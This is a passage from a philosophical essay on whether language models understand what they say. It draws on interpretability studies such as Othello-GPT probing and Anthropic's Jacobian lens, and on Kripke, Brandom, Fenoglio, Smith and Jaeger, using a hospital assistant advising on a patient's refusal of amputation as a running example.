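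If Qwen had found the right rule in 63% of the puzzles and always applied it correctly, it would have solved 63% of them completely. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved only about 1%. The actual result suggests that the best models find some rules and apply them reliably, but often have a rule that works only some of the time or make mistakes applying a good one.

Mondorf and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 may come from better concepts or from better shortcuts, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

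### Predicting orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be but not explain why. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that could predict orbits had also learned the law behind them.

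Researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million weights and learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. The researchers then gave it a little extra training to predict the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A physics student who knew the law would need very few examples to learn this task.

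The model did badly, even on our own solar system, where it had been given 1% of the true forces. The researchers also used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. When they applied it to the model's predictions for five samples of solar systems, it found a different wrong formula for each. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers instead trained a predictor on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

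Learning Newton's law may have done little to improve the model's predictions. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so Kepler's ellipses were enough for nearly perfect predictions. A small planet's mass has hardly any effect on its orbit, so even a physicist couldn't learn much about that mass from the planet's positions. This may account for some of the errors across many solar systems, but it doesn't easily explain the poor results on our own solar system, where the model had been given some of the true forces.

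Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design did recover the law of gravitation from orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) argues that a transformer's inductive biases, its tendencies to generalise in some ways and not others, influence which world model it learns. So good predictions don't guarantee that a network has found the underlying law, but a network can find it.

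### Looking inside

Maudlin thinks it matters how a system produces its answers. Researchers can examine this more directly in a language model than in a brain, because they can read and change every number inside the model.

One method is probing. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues used it on Othello-GPT, a model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They recorded the model's internal activity after each move in many games, then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe also worked on new games, so the activity contained information about the board.

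A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to what it would have been if one disc had been the other colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence that the model used its representation of the board to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues found limits to what Othello models learn. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a player who thinks in terms of boards would treat those sequences alike when learning a new task. A transformer already trained on Othello games did this no better than one that started with random weights. When the researchers trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The models had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed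 to predict legal moves. This is compatible with Li's result, because a model can use a partial representation of the board for one task but not for another.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts such findings into three levels of understanding. At the first level, a model has an internal state that unites the different forms in which a thing can appear, such as its name, a description and a picture. At the second, it connects such states into facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board. At the third, it replaces many memorised facts with a compact method that generates them.

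In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed how a small network reached the third level while learning to add numbers on a circle, as we do when we say that five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. At first the network was in effect a look-up table. It had memorised the sums in its training data and could do no others. After much more training, it developed a general method that treats addition as rotation, and then gradually lost the memorised answers.

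Beckmann and Queloz think such findings make it increasingly hard to claim that language models only imitate linguistic patterns. They also point out that, unlike people, models use many mechanisms in parallel. A model may have both a general method and several shortcuts for the same question, which could explain why it answers hard questions well but gives strange answers to easy ones.

Newer work has looked for concepts that a model can use for many purposes. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Anthropic's Claude models with what they call the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the activity in each layer is a long list of numbers, h. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a tiny change in h would change the activity in the final layer, for the current word and later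 ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)]

Here E means the average. The final layer determines the model's next word, so J shows which words a given pattern of activity tends to make the model produce, now or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the part of the activity that corresponded to "Soccer" with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered that it had thought of rugby. They also divided the activity for each concept into a part the lens could read, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the readable part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

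The lens selects these states for their effect on words, so their influence on what the model says isn't very surprising. A test of mental arithmetic is more informative. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers, although neither word appeared in the text. A look-up table would have returned seven without first producing nine. When the researchers suppressed the states the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

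Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these states to thoughts that people can describe and control, such as a plan to go shopping, rather than to the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The comparison comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with one of its researchers before publication, and the report changed partly in response to their questions (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

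Anthropic was studying its own models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. In its basic form, the lens can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, so it might miss a concept such as "informed refusal" even if it is present in the model.

### Would better evidence settle the question?

Suppose researchers test the hospital assistant in all these ways. It defines refusal correctly and recognises it in hundreds of unfamiliar cases. It has one internal state for patients who have made up their minds and another for patients who are frightened. When the researchers swap the two states, the assistant's advice about Mrs Hale changes as it should.

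On one view, we would then know nearly everything about whether the assistant understands refusal. Understanding comes in degrees and depends on internal organisation, so we should ask how many cases the assistant can handle, how well its knowledge fits together and how far it depends on shortcuts. A simple yes or no may mislead, especially for machines. Nguyen points out that human understanding usually grows smoothly from beginner to expert, whereas a model may solve research problems in mathematics and still wrongly rank 9.11 above 9.9.

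People who hold this view can still disagree about how closely a system's organisation must resemble ours. Maudlin requires a system to work in an "appropriately similar" way, but he doesn't say how similar, and he accepts that we don't yet know how our own brains do it. Beckmann and Queloz would rather compare the two kinds of understanding than require them to match.

On the other view, this evidence couldn't settle the matter, because understanding requires something more. Searle, for example, could say that the assistant's internal states are just more symbols, and that their good order shows only that the rule book is well organised. Others think understanding requires conscious experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has any, and Hugging Face concludes that their results don't show whether it does.

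Turing's point about other minds applies to this view too. The fact that other people have brains like ours is a good reason to believe they understand, but the fact that a machine lacks one is little reason to deny that it could. If birds were the only things we had seen fly, we would have good reason to think a newly discovered bird could fly, but little reason to think that flight requires feathers.

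Under the second view, critics of AI also can't consistently say both that no evidence could reveal a lack of understanding and that machines will fail because they lack it. If the extra ingredient affects what a system can do, a machine without it should eventually fail at something, and that failure would be evidence that it lacks understanding. If the ingredient has no such effect, a machine could do everything a doctor does without it. In that case, Mrs Hale's doctor might be able to rely on the assistant completely, even if it understood nothing.

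## Does meaning depend on following norms?

A clock that is always ten minutes slow is regular. It is wrong only because people have a standard for telling the time, and nobody could find that standard by examining the gears. Philosophers call such a standard a norm, and norms make a belief, an act or the use of a word correct or incorrect. A regularity is only a pattern in what happens. Some philosophers think that meaning depends on norms and that a language model has only regularities, however well organised it is inside.

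### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew a puzzle about norms from the later work of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose Anna has done thousands of additions, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

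x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Kripke admits that this is a crazy thing to say, but every sum Anna has done fits both functions. For example, 12 plus 10 and 12 quus 10 are both 22. Her past answers therefore don't show which function she was computing.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking what makes it true that "plus", as Anna used it, stood for the sum. The sceptic isn't questioning her memory or her arithmetic, and the sum of 68 and 57 is certainly 125. Any answer to the sceptic must also show why she ought to say 125, and not merely that she is inclined to.

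Anna might reply that she learned a rule. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting for small heaps but different results for large ones. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule she offers to explain "count" in the same way.

What she would say if someone asked her for a sum doesn't show that she means plus either. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so her dispositions also fit a function that gives the sum for every pair of numbers she could ever handle and 5 for the rest. Dispositions include bad habits, too. Someone who regularly answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7 seems to mean plus and to keep making the same mistake. If she meant whatever function fitted her answers,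 all those answers would be right.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about Anna alone settles what she means. Other people can still justifiably say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they can correct her when she disagrees. A castaway who had been alone since birth would have nobody to correct him, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a community's dispositions are also finite, and fit deviant functions just as Anna's do. Whatever seems right to the community would then be right. Kripke's solution explains how Anna can be wrong, since others can disagree with her, but it has trouble explaining how the whole community could be wrong.

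### Models and brains

The puzzle fits language models well, because they learn to use words from a record of how people have used them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply it to these models directly in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. A model's training text is finite, so it is consistent with many different ways of continuing, and testing the model on new examples only makes the record longer. They report on models that had learned addition from numbers up to a certain length. The models were almost perfect within that range, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. The researchers examined six methods for helping models generalise. Many helped, some considerably, but none removed the collapse.

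They argue that a model that had acquired the rule would become gradually less accurate as the numbers got longer, as people do because they make more slips. That is reasonable evidence about these models, but Kripke's argument doesn't depend on it. His sceptic would make the same challenge to a model that added million-digit numbers perfectly, because there is always a longer number. A sudden collapse can also have another cause. Barman and colleagues mention research showing that success with longer numbers depends strongly on how a network represents the positions of the digits, so a model that has acquired the rule might still fail because it loses track of those positions.

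They recommend testing whether a model gets the answer to a word problem and also whether it can state the general formula behind the problem and apply it to new numbers. This would show more about how the model works than a single score does, but by their own argument it would still be a finite test.

Looking inside a model doesn't answer the sceptic either. The small network that learned to add by rotation certainly had a general method. But a real network has limited precision and sometimes misfires, and calling an output a misfire assumes that the network was supposed to be adding. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, training supplies that standard by giving the network's states a function. The sceptic can answer that training rewarded plus and quus equally, since they never differed on the training examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that training preserved one particular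 mechanism, and that this mechanism adds. But to say that it adds, we must already know which of its outputs count as misfires, and that is what the sceptic questioned in the first place.

All of this also applies to Anna's brain. It has a finite number of cells and a finite history, and it misfires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who pointed out that such arguments depend only on features of content, not on features of whatever has the content. They would therefore apply to "anything said to possess content". Anyone who uses Kripke's argument to show that machines mean nothing needs to identify a relevant difference to exempt people from it.

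The community is the usual candidate for what holds a speaker to a rule. Barman and colleagues note that other people do this through continuing correction, whereas a model in a test is only scored against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". This contrast is less true of chatbots in daily use, because their users correct them all the time. Such corrections often last only as long as the conversation, unless developers use them in training. Whether a chatbot takes part in a practice or is only affected by it depends on what taking part requires.

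### Giving and asking for reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave an influential answer in 1956. He argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing her in "the logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say, rather than describing what is going on inside her. Someone who says that it is cold outside can explain how she knows and conclude that she needs a coat. A thermometer also responds reliably to cold, but it can't justify its reading or draw conclusions from it.

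Robert Brandom built a theory of language on this idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994). On his account, to assert something is to take on a commitment. When a registrar tells a colleague that Mrs Hale has gangrene in her foot, she commits herself to whatever follows, such as that some of the tissue has died, and she can no longer consistently say that the foot is healthy. The colleague can ask what entitles her to the claim, and she might answer that she examined the foot. If he then repeats the claim and someone questions it, he can refer them to her. Speakers keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls "scorekeeping", and he thinks that words get their meaning from their role in this practice.

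Brandom's theory resembles conceptual role theory, but he explains a word's role by the conclusions people ought to draw, not just those they usually draw. Many of these inferences don't depend on logic. For example, "It is raining, so the pavement will be wet" is a good inference because of what rain is. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) explains that Brandom can treat such inferences as valid insofar as people endorse them in practice. His theory also covers the situations that call for a word, such as seeing a blackened toe, and the consequences of using it, such as booking an operating theatre. The paper suggests that models which handle images as well as text could fit this part of the theory.

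Brandom's account explains why overclaiming does harm. Someone who has seen the results of one small trial may write that a drug always works. Readers can take that as settled and build on it. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that nobody will ever hold the writer accountable for the conclusions those readers reach. This happens sometimes with human writers and nearly every time with a language model.

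A parrot that had learned to squawk "gangrene" at the sight of blackened toes might always be right, and a hospital might even find it useful, but it wouldn't have committed itself to anything. Some philosophers conclude that the same is true of a language model, despite its much larger repertoire. They argue that if a system only matches regularities in what people say, nobody can hold it to its words, so it hasn't said anything.

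### Asymmetric communication

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends a strong version of this view. He accepts that people and language models communicate, because people interpret what a model produces and act on it. But he thinks the norms are all on the human side. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when someone relies on it. An output that nobody reads has no standing in any conversation. An output can be wrong, but the model hasn't made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything. Fenoglio therefore thinks "hallucination" is the wrong word for a model's fabrications, since people are expecting truth from text that was never guaranteed to be true.

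He also considers evidence that models can monitor themselves. Models trained to behave in particular ways, for example, could describe these tendencies. In another experiment, a researcher planted concepts in a model's internal activity, and the model sometimes reported them, though very unreliably. Fenoglio replies that such results show only what causes what. In his view, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge you, penalise you and stop taking your word for things. He writes, "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion". Similarly, we can't tell whether someone is a judge by testing how well she knows the law.

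The comparison with judges shows that the argument implies little about capability. Someone can know more law than any judge and still lack the authority to sentence anyone. Likewise, if Fenoglio is right, a machine could match people at every task that a test can score and still not mean anything by its words.

The argument also makes a machine's exclusion depend on people, since people appoint judges. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position, and denies only that it could get one by becoming more capable. But he also thinks that anyone who now treats a chatbot as an agent answerable for its claims is making a category mistake. That is harder to defend if standing comes from how people treat one another. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, and the first people to accept one weren't making a category mistake. Fenoglio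 could reply that people don't really treat chatbots as answerable, because they may argue with one but sue the company when its advice injures somebody. That seems true now, but people could change this practice.

Someone who accepts Brandom's theory might also take a more favourable view of the machine. Suppose the assistant tells the doctor that Mrs Hale understands the consequences of refusing, and the doctor objects that an hour ago she said her foot would heal by itself. The assistant withdraws its statement and the advice based on it, which was to respect her refusal, but keeps its description of the gangrene, which the objection doesn't affect. It has kept track of what it was committed to and why. If it could do this reliably when challenged in unfamiliar ways, it would be doing much of what Brandom's scorekeepers do. Models have often failed at simpler versions of this task. In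 the study of potemkin understanding, some gave an answer in one conversation and marked it wrong in another.

Fenoglio would say that even a perfect performance only produces text that fits the score people keep. But a neuroscientist could similarly say that a medical student's brain only produces words that fit the score her examiners keep. The difference would have to be that the student has a place among people who hold her to what she says. John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith would add that she must care whether what she says is true.

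### Must a speaker use words correctly?

Other philosophers deny that meaning creates any obligations. Both sides agree that if "green" means green, it is correct to apply the word to green things and incorrect to apply it to others. Boghossian, following Kripke, inferred that the speaker ought to use the word that way. *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, two leading critics of this inference, explains that "correct" may only sort uses into true and false ones, without implying that the speaker ought to do anything.

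The obligations are also hard to state. Anandi Hattiangadi defines the norm as requiring a speaker to apply a word to everything it is true of and to nothing else. *Oughts and Thoughts*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses Maria, who means table by "table". The norm would oblige Maria to apply the word to every table, which she couldn't do in a lifetime and has no reason to attempt.

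One repair is the rule that she ought to call something a table only if it is one. On one reading, this is too weak, because it implies that she needn't call a chair a table, but not that she mustn't. Another is the rule that she may call something a table if and only if it is one. This requires nothing impossible of her, but critics deny that even a permission follows merely from what the word is true of.

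Lies make the critics' view easier to believe. If Mrs Hale's son tells her that her foot looks better when it looks worse, he may have done something wrong, but he hasn't misused the word "better". His lie works only because the word has its usual meaning. If he ought to have said "worse", it is because he ought to be honest with his mother. *Normativity and correctness* (2008) objects that Kripke and Brandom never claimed that people must speak truthfully in order to speak meaningfully, and that Hattiangadi overlooks an important class of semantic rules. The objection is fair to Brandom, who holds that speakers, including liars, are obliged to defend their claims or withdraw them.

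The dispute about machines depends more on another distinction that Glüer and Wikforss draw, between norms that follow from meaning and norms that create it. The rules of chess create checkmate, whereas a speed limit only regulates driving, which people could do without one. If norms only follow from meaning, as *Machines of Meaning* (2024) holds, critics of AI can't start from the claim that a model has no obligations, because they would have to know whether it meant anything before they could know whether it had any. They need Brandom's more ambitious view that norms create meaning. Showing that "correct" doesn't imply "ought" doesn't refute that view, but it removes the simplest reason for thinking that meaning involves norms at all.

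If meaning requires no norms, a model's words could be true or false even though nobody could hold the model to them. But to show that they are true or false, we would still need to explain what connects the name "Mrs Hale" to the person.

### Can a chatbot assert or promise?

In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) ask whether current chatbots make assertions, and find reasons for and against. They reject the proposal that a chatbot asserts things only as a proxy, perhaps for the company that runs it, as a press officer speaks for a ministry. They also reject the proposal that users are engaging in a kind of make-believe. Based on how assertion develops, they argue that what chatbots do belongs to an intermediate category, proto-assertion.

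A toddler who says "doggy gone" tells her parents something, though they wouldn't ask her to justify it. As she grows up, they will ask her for reasons more often, and she will learn to expect it. A chatbot may produce far better justifications than a toddler without ever becoming answerable for them, so if it is a proto-asserter, it could remain one forever.

Some philosophers object that assertion requires an intention and that chatbots have none. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the reply that we could call what chatbots do "quasi-assertion" and still learn from it in the usual way. One of its examples is a gate change announced over an airport loudspeaker. If a staff member makes an assertion by announcing it, it isn't obvious why a computer doesn't. Passengers will find the right gate either way, but they could also learn the time from a clock, and clocks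 don't assert anything. The announcement is more like an assertion than a clock is, because passengers can complain to the airport if it makes them miss their flight.

Promises are harder for a chatbot than assertions, because a promise has to create an obligation. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she will get a refund, the airline may owe her one, just as it might if a clerk had told her. In that case the airline has made a promise through the chatbot. But if the hospital assistant tells Mrs Hale that it will check on her tomorrow, and it has no means of doing so, it is hard to see who has promised her anything. Engineers could give it a memory and a schedule so that it would check on her. Its statement would then be a reliable prediction, but that wouldn't make it a promise, since a railway timetable is also a fairly reliable prediction. If nobody came, Mrs Hale would have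 a complaint against the hospital.

### Correcting, recognising and answering for a mistake

A registrar misplaces a decimal point and prescribes ten times the right dose. Her consultant may make her practise the calculation until she stops getting it wrong. She may also notice the mistake herself when she rereads the chart, and she may have to explain it to the patient's family.

People often get corrected, spot an error or have to answer for one without the other two happening. Parents correct a toddler's grammar long before she can hear what is wrong with it. A retired surgeon may spot an error in an old operation note that nobody will ask him about. A hospital's chief executive may have to answer for a wrong dose that she couldn't have spotted.

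When developers train a language model, they correct it by changing its weights, which doesn't require the model to recognise its errors. Models do recognise some of their errors, as GPT-4o did when it saw that the lines it had written didn't rhyme, and they score higher if they use this ability to revise their answers. Being answerable for an error affects who has to put things right, but it doesn't raise a model's score.

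Suppose Mrs Hale had understood less than the assistant told the doctor she did. She knew that the surgeons wanted to amputate, but she thought she could go home now and change her mind in the autumn. When the doctor discovers this and tells the assistant, it agrees that it was wrong, apologises and rewrites its advice. Its developers may later use the conversation to train a better version. But the doctor has to go back to the ward, tell Mrs Hale that she will probably not live until the autumn, and explain why nobody made sure she knew.

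## Must something matter to a system for it to understand?

When the doctor returns to the ward, Mrs Hale has pulled the blanket over her bad foot. The ward has six beds, a trolley, a half-eaten lunch and a radio playing somewhere. Mrs Hale mentions that her sister never woke up from an operation, and the doctor notices at once because this may explain why Mrs Hale refused. The doctor never notices the number of ceiling tiles, even though nobody gave the doctor a rule that sisters are relevant and ceiling tiles are not.

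Some philosophers argue that acting well in an open situation, where nobody has settled beforehand which facts will count, requires picking out what is relevant. They think relevance depends on what matters, and that nothing matters to a computer. They conclude that a computer can't act well in such situations unless people have already picked out the relevant facts for it.

The argument has a gap. Relevance could depend on what matters to somebody other than the system. A metal detector, for example, finds what matters to a treasure hunter, though nothing matters to the detector. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that in an open situation, a system can find what is relevant only if something matters to the system itself.

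### The frame problem

In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a technical form of the difficulty, which they called the frame problem. A program that plans actions needs a description of what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Moving a cup doesn't change the colour of the walls or the date, and nobody could write a separate rule for every such fact.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third robot designed to ignore irrelevant consequences, and the bomb goes off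 while the robot is listing the thousands of consequences it should ignore.

Logicians later found compact ways to state that most things stay the same, but these don't help the third robot. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the wider problem as explaining how "non-magical systems" can think and act according to what is relevant, which depends on context. Rules of thumb help with particular kinds of problem. A chess program can ignore moves that lose the queen for nothing, but that rule doesn't help on a hospital ward.

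The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, thought that more rules would never enable a program to tell what is relevant. Suppose programmers give a program a description of what to look for at a typical birthday party, such as a cake, presents and guests. To use it, the program must first recognise that it is at a birthday party. For that it needs another description, of which facts are relevant to recognising parties, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people escape this regress because they are already in the middle of a situation, with a body, skills and things to do. They "zero in" on what is relevant without going through the alternatives one by one.

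*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a current version of the idea that relevance depends on what matters, describing values as "relevance filters". Vision, for example, concentrates on dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background. A disgusting taste is unpleasant, but it is also an implicit prediction that the food will make you ill.

### Haugeland's complaint

The philosopher John Haugeland applied a similar thought to language in 1979. He wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". According to the Lancaster University lecture notes *The Prospects for AI*, he meant that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that an experience could diminish or enlarge them. Guilt, shame and embarrassment all involve such a sense, and Haugeland thought that a listener needs it to understand some of what people say.

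Suppose a man describes waving back at a stranger who turned out to be waving at someone behind him. A translator could get every word right and still miss the point of the story if she didn't see that the man had embarrassed himself. Haugeland inferred that understanding language can't be separated from having feelings about how one's life is going.

*Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his view to language models and contrasts additive and transformative theories of understanding. On an additive theory, caring is like the milk in tea, and a machine could lack it and still have our ability to process language. On a transformative theory, caring is more like the egg yolk in mayonnaise, without which there is only oil and vinegar. Haugeland's view was transformative, since he thought caring, and the capacity to take responsibility that goes with it, made understanding possible.

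The embarrassing story doesn't establish a claim that strong. A judge who has never been jealous can understand a jealous defendant. Haugeland could reply, probably correctly, that she draws on times she has felt hurt and afraid. But a language model can now translate the story about the wave and explain why the man blushed. If the model has no feelings to draw on, either the task doesn't require them or what the model is doing falls short of understanding.

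### Smith on reckoning and judgment

Brian Cantwell Smith, a Canadian philosopher and computer scientist who died in 2025, developed the idea furthest. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished two kinds of intelligence, reckoning and judgment. His talk *Reckoning and Judgment* describes reckoning as the calculative rationality at which computers excel. Judgment is deliberative thought that is dispassionate, appropriate to the situation and "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Someone who is dispassionate in Smith's sense still cares, as a good referee cares a great deal whether the ball crossed the line but not which team wins.

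Smith thought judgment begins with something more basic than ethics, the ability to take something to be an object at all. For example, the number of islands off a coast depends on whether we count every rock that shows at low tide, and a sailor may have reason to count rocks that a postman would ignore. Smith used the term "registering" for finding the world intelligible in a way that supports our projects. Early AI researchers assumed that the world comes divided into objects and gave their programs a symbol for each, but Smith thought intelligence has to achieve that division itself.

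To register an object as an object, a system must also distinguish it from whatever description it happens to fit. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes Smith's example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before it does so, someone swaps the stick, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer couldn't even have distinguished the stick the user meant from "whatever is in the slot". A nurse who brings tablets for Mrs Hale and finds someone else in her bed can make this kind of distinction, and so doesn't give the tablets to that person.

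An engineer could make the computer check the stick's serial number. Smith could answer that this only replaces one description with another, since a trickster could copy the serial number as well. But an identical twin could fool the nurse too. The nurse is supposed to differ from the computer because she knows there is a fact about which woman is Mrs Hale, whatever is on the wristband, and would change her mind if she found out she was wrong. Smith called this deferring to the world, which means giving the world precedence over a representation when the two conflict.

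He then added that a system must do more than notice the disagreement. There must be right and wrong for the system, and "that difference must matter, to it". A sat-nav with an old map may show a car crossing open fields when the car is on a new bypass. The sat-nav can recalculate the route, but the mismatch is a problem only for the driver.

It is hard to say what Smith's requirement of commitment adds. A robot that rechecked its map whenever its wheels hit something unexpected would defer to the world in everything it did, but Smith would still require it to be committed to getting the world right. Keer says she can't tell when he is sketching a definite mechanism and when he is leaving room for a future theory. In a comment on her review, David Chapman suggests that nobody clearly understands what "actually caring about the world" could mean, though he agrees with Smith that it is necessary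 and that AI systems lack it.

Melanie Mitchell, who knew Smith for over thirty years, thinks he was right. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell (2026) counts gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code and fluent conversation as achievements of reckoning. Smith wrote in 2019 that no approach to AI had begun to address what building judgment would involve, and Mitchell says this is still true. She shares his fears that people will rely on reckoning where they need judgment, and that they will come to expect no more than reckoning from one another. Chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have none, because they have no self with anything at stake.

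Mitchell's claim that AI can't yet deal reliably with "everything else", meaning whatever its training left out, can be tested. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence against it, though those games are far simpler than a hospital ward. Her claim that nothing is at stake for a chatbot is harder to test, and she presents it as her own view.

### Things that are good or bad for a bacterium

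Some biologists and philosophers think meaning starts when things can be good or bad for a system. Sugar keeps a bacterium alive, but it is neither good nor bad for a stone. Jaeger (2023) points out in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that a living cell continually makes its own parts. It builds proteins and fats, assembles them into a membrane and machinery, and controls what passes through the membrane so that it can keep building. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-making. A cell's most basic goal is to keep going, and Jaeger says "nobody told it to do so". To keep going it must also act, as when a bacterium swims towards food and away from poison. He doesn't think this requires consciousness or even thought.

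The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-making alone doesn't explain how a cell's situation can be better or worse while it lives, since a cell either keeps itself going or dies. But many organisms respond to danger before they reach the point at which they would die. A bacterium that moves on when food is running low is regulating itself to stay away from that point, and Di Paolo argued that this makes some conditions better for it than others.

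Jaeger contrasts this with an algorithm, whose goals always come from outside. Someone chose a language model's task of completing text, supplied the data and built the computer that runs the program. Jaeger says even the most capable language model acts on behalf of someone else.

But a bacterium didn't choose to need sugar. Natural selection shaped its behaviour, much as training shapes a model's. Jaeger's best answer is that a bacterium's swimming helps keep it alive, while a model's predictions don't repair the computer it runs on. It isn't obvious why this difference should matter for understanding. A bacterium has needs and understands nothing, so needs aren't sufficient for understanding. Jaeger has to show that they are necessary.

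People also care about many things that don't help them survive. Jaeger notes that organisms sometimes sacrifice themselves for relatives, which evolution can explain, and treats human suicide as a peculiar exception. Mrs Hale would rather spend her last weeks at home than live longer without her leg, which is neither a sacrifice for relatives nor an attempt to die. Her ancestors' need to survive may explain why anything matters to her, but it doesn't explain why home matters more than survival. If concern can differ this much from the biological need it came from, we need a further reason to think that it could never have a different origin.

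### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, use the biology to argue that organisms can do something computers can't. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with goals. A fallen tree is a bridge to a fox, food to a beetle and an obstacle to a cyclist.

They argue that general intelligence includes finding new affordances, as when someone without a hammer uses a shoe as one. Nobody can list all the uses of a shoe in advance, because they depend on what the user wants and can do, and on what else is available. They conclude that no algorithm can deal with such uses, and that robots can't either, since algorithms control them. They also say that choosing a goal requires wanting something, and that wanting something requires having needs.

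One of their illustrations is a riddle from a mathematics department's coffee room. It looks like a set of strange sums, and anyone who treats it as algebra gets a complicated answer. The easy solution is to count the closed loops in the digits, so that an 8 counts as two and a 1 as none. Finding it requires seeing the digits as shapes instead of numbers. The riddle wouldn't be a good test of a language model, though, because versions of it have circulated widely online.

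The step from "nobody can list the uses" to "no algorithm can find them" is doubtful. Nobody can list all the products of whole numbers either, but a short program can calculate any of them. Roli and colleagues could reply that fixed rules determine what counts as an answer in multiplication, whereas nothing determines in advance what counts as a use for a shoe. But a program doesn't need a complete definition of uses to look for them, and people don't start with one either. The program could propose a use, imagine or try it, and keep what works.

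Roli and colleagues also have to explain how brains find new uses for things. If a computer could in principle simulate everything that happens in a person's brain and surroundings, it could simulate her finding a use for the shoe. They therefore need to show that something in living things is beyond computation. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) do claim that agency and cognition are "fundamentally not computational", but the impossibility of finishing a list of uses isn't enough to support that claim.

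A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, disputes the claim that a machine's actions don't come from the history of its internal organisation. They argue that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its weights, and more in the text of the current conversation. That is a good answer if "history" means memory, but it doesn't show that the model makes or maintains itself, which is the kind of organisation Roli and colleagues think matters.

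### Picking out what is relevant by calculation

Haugeland gave the example "I left my raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet." We know immediately that "it" means the raincoat, though a bathtub can be wet too. A programmer who tried to write down everything that makes this obvious would soon be writing about rain, floors and the purpose of bathtubs. Current language models interpret such sentences easily without hand-written rules.

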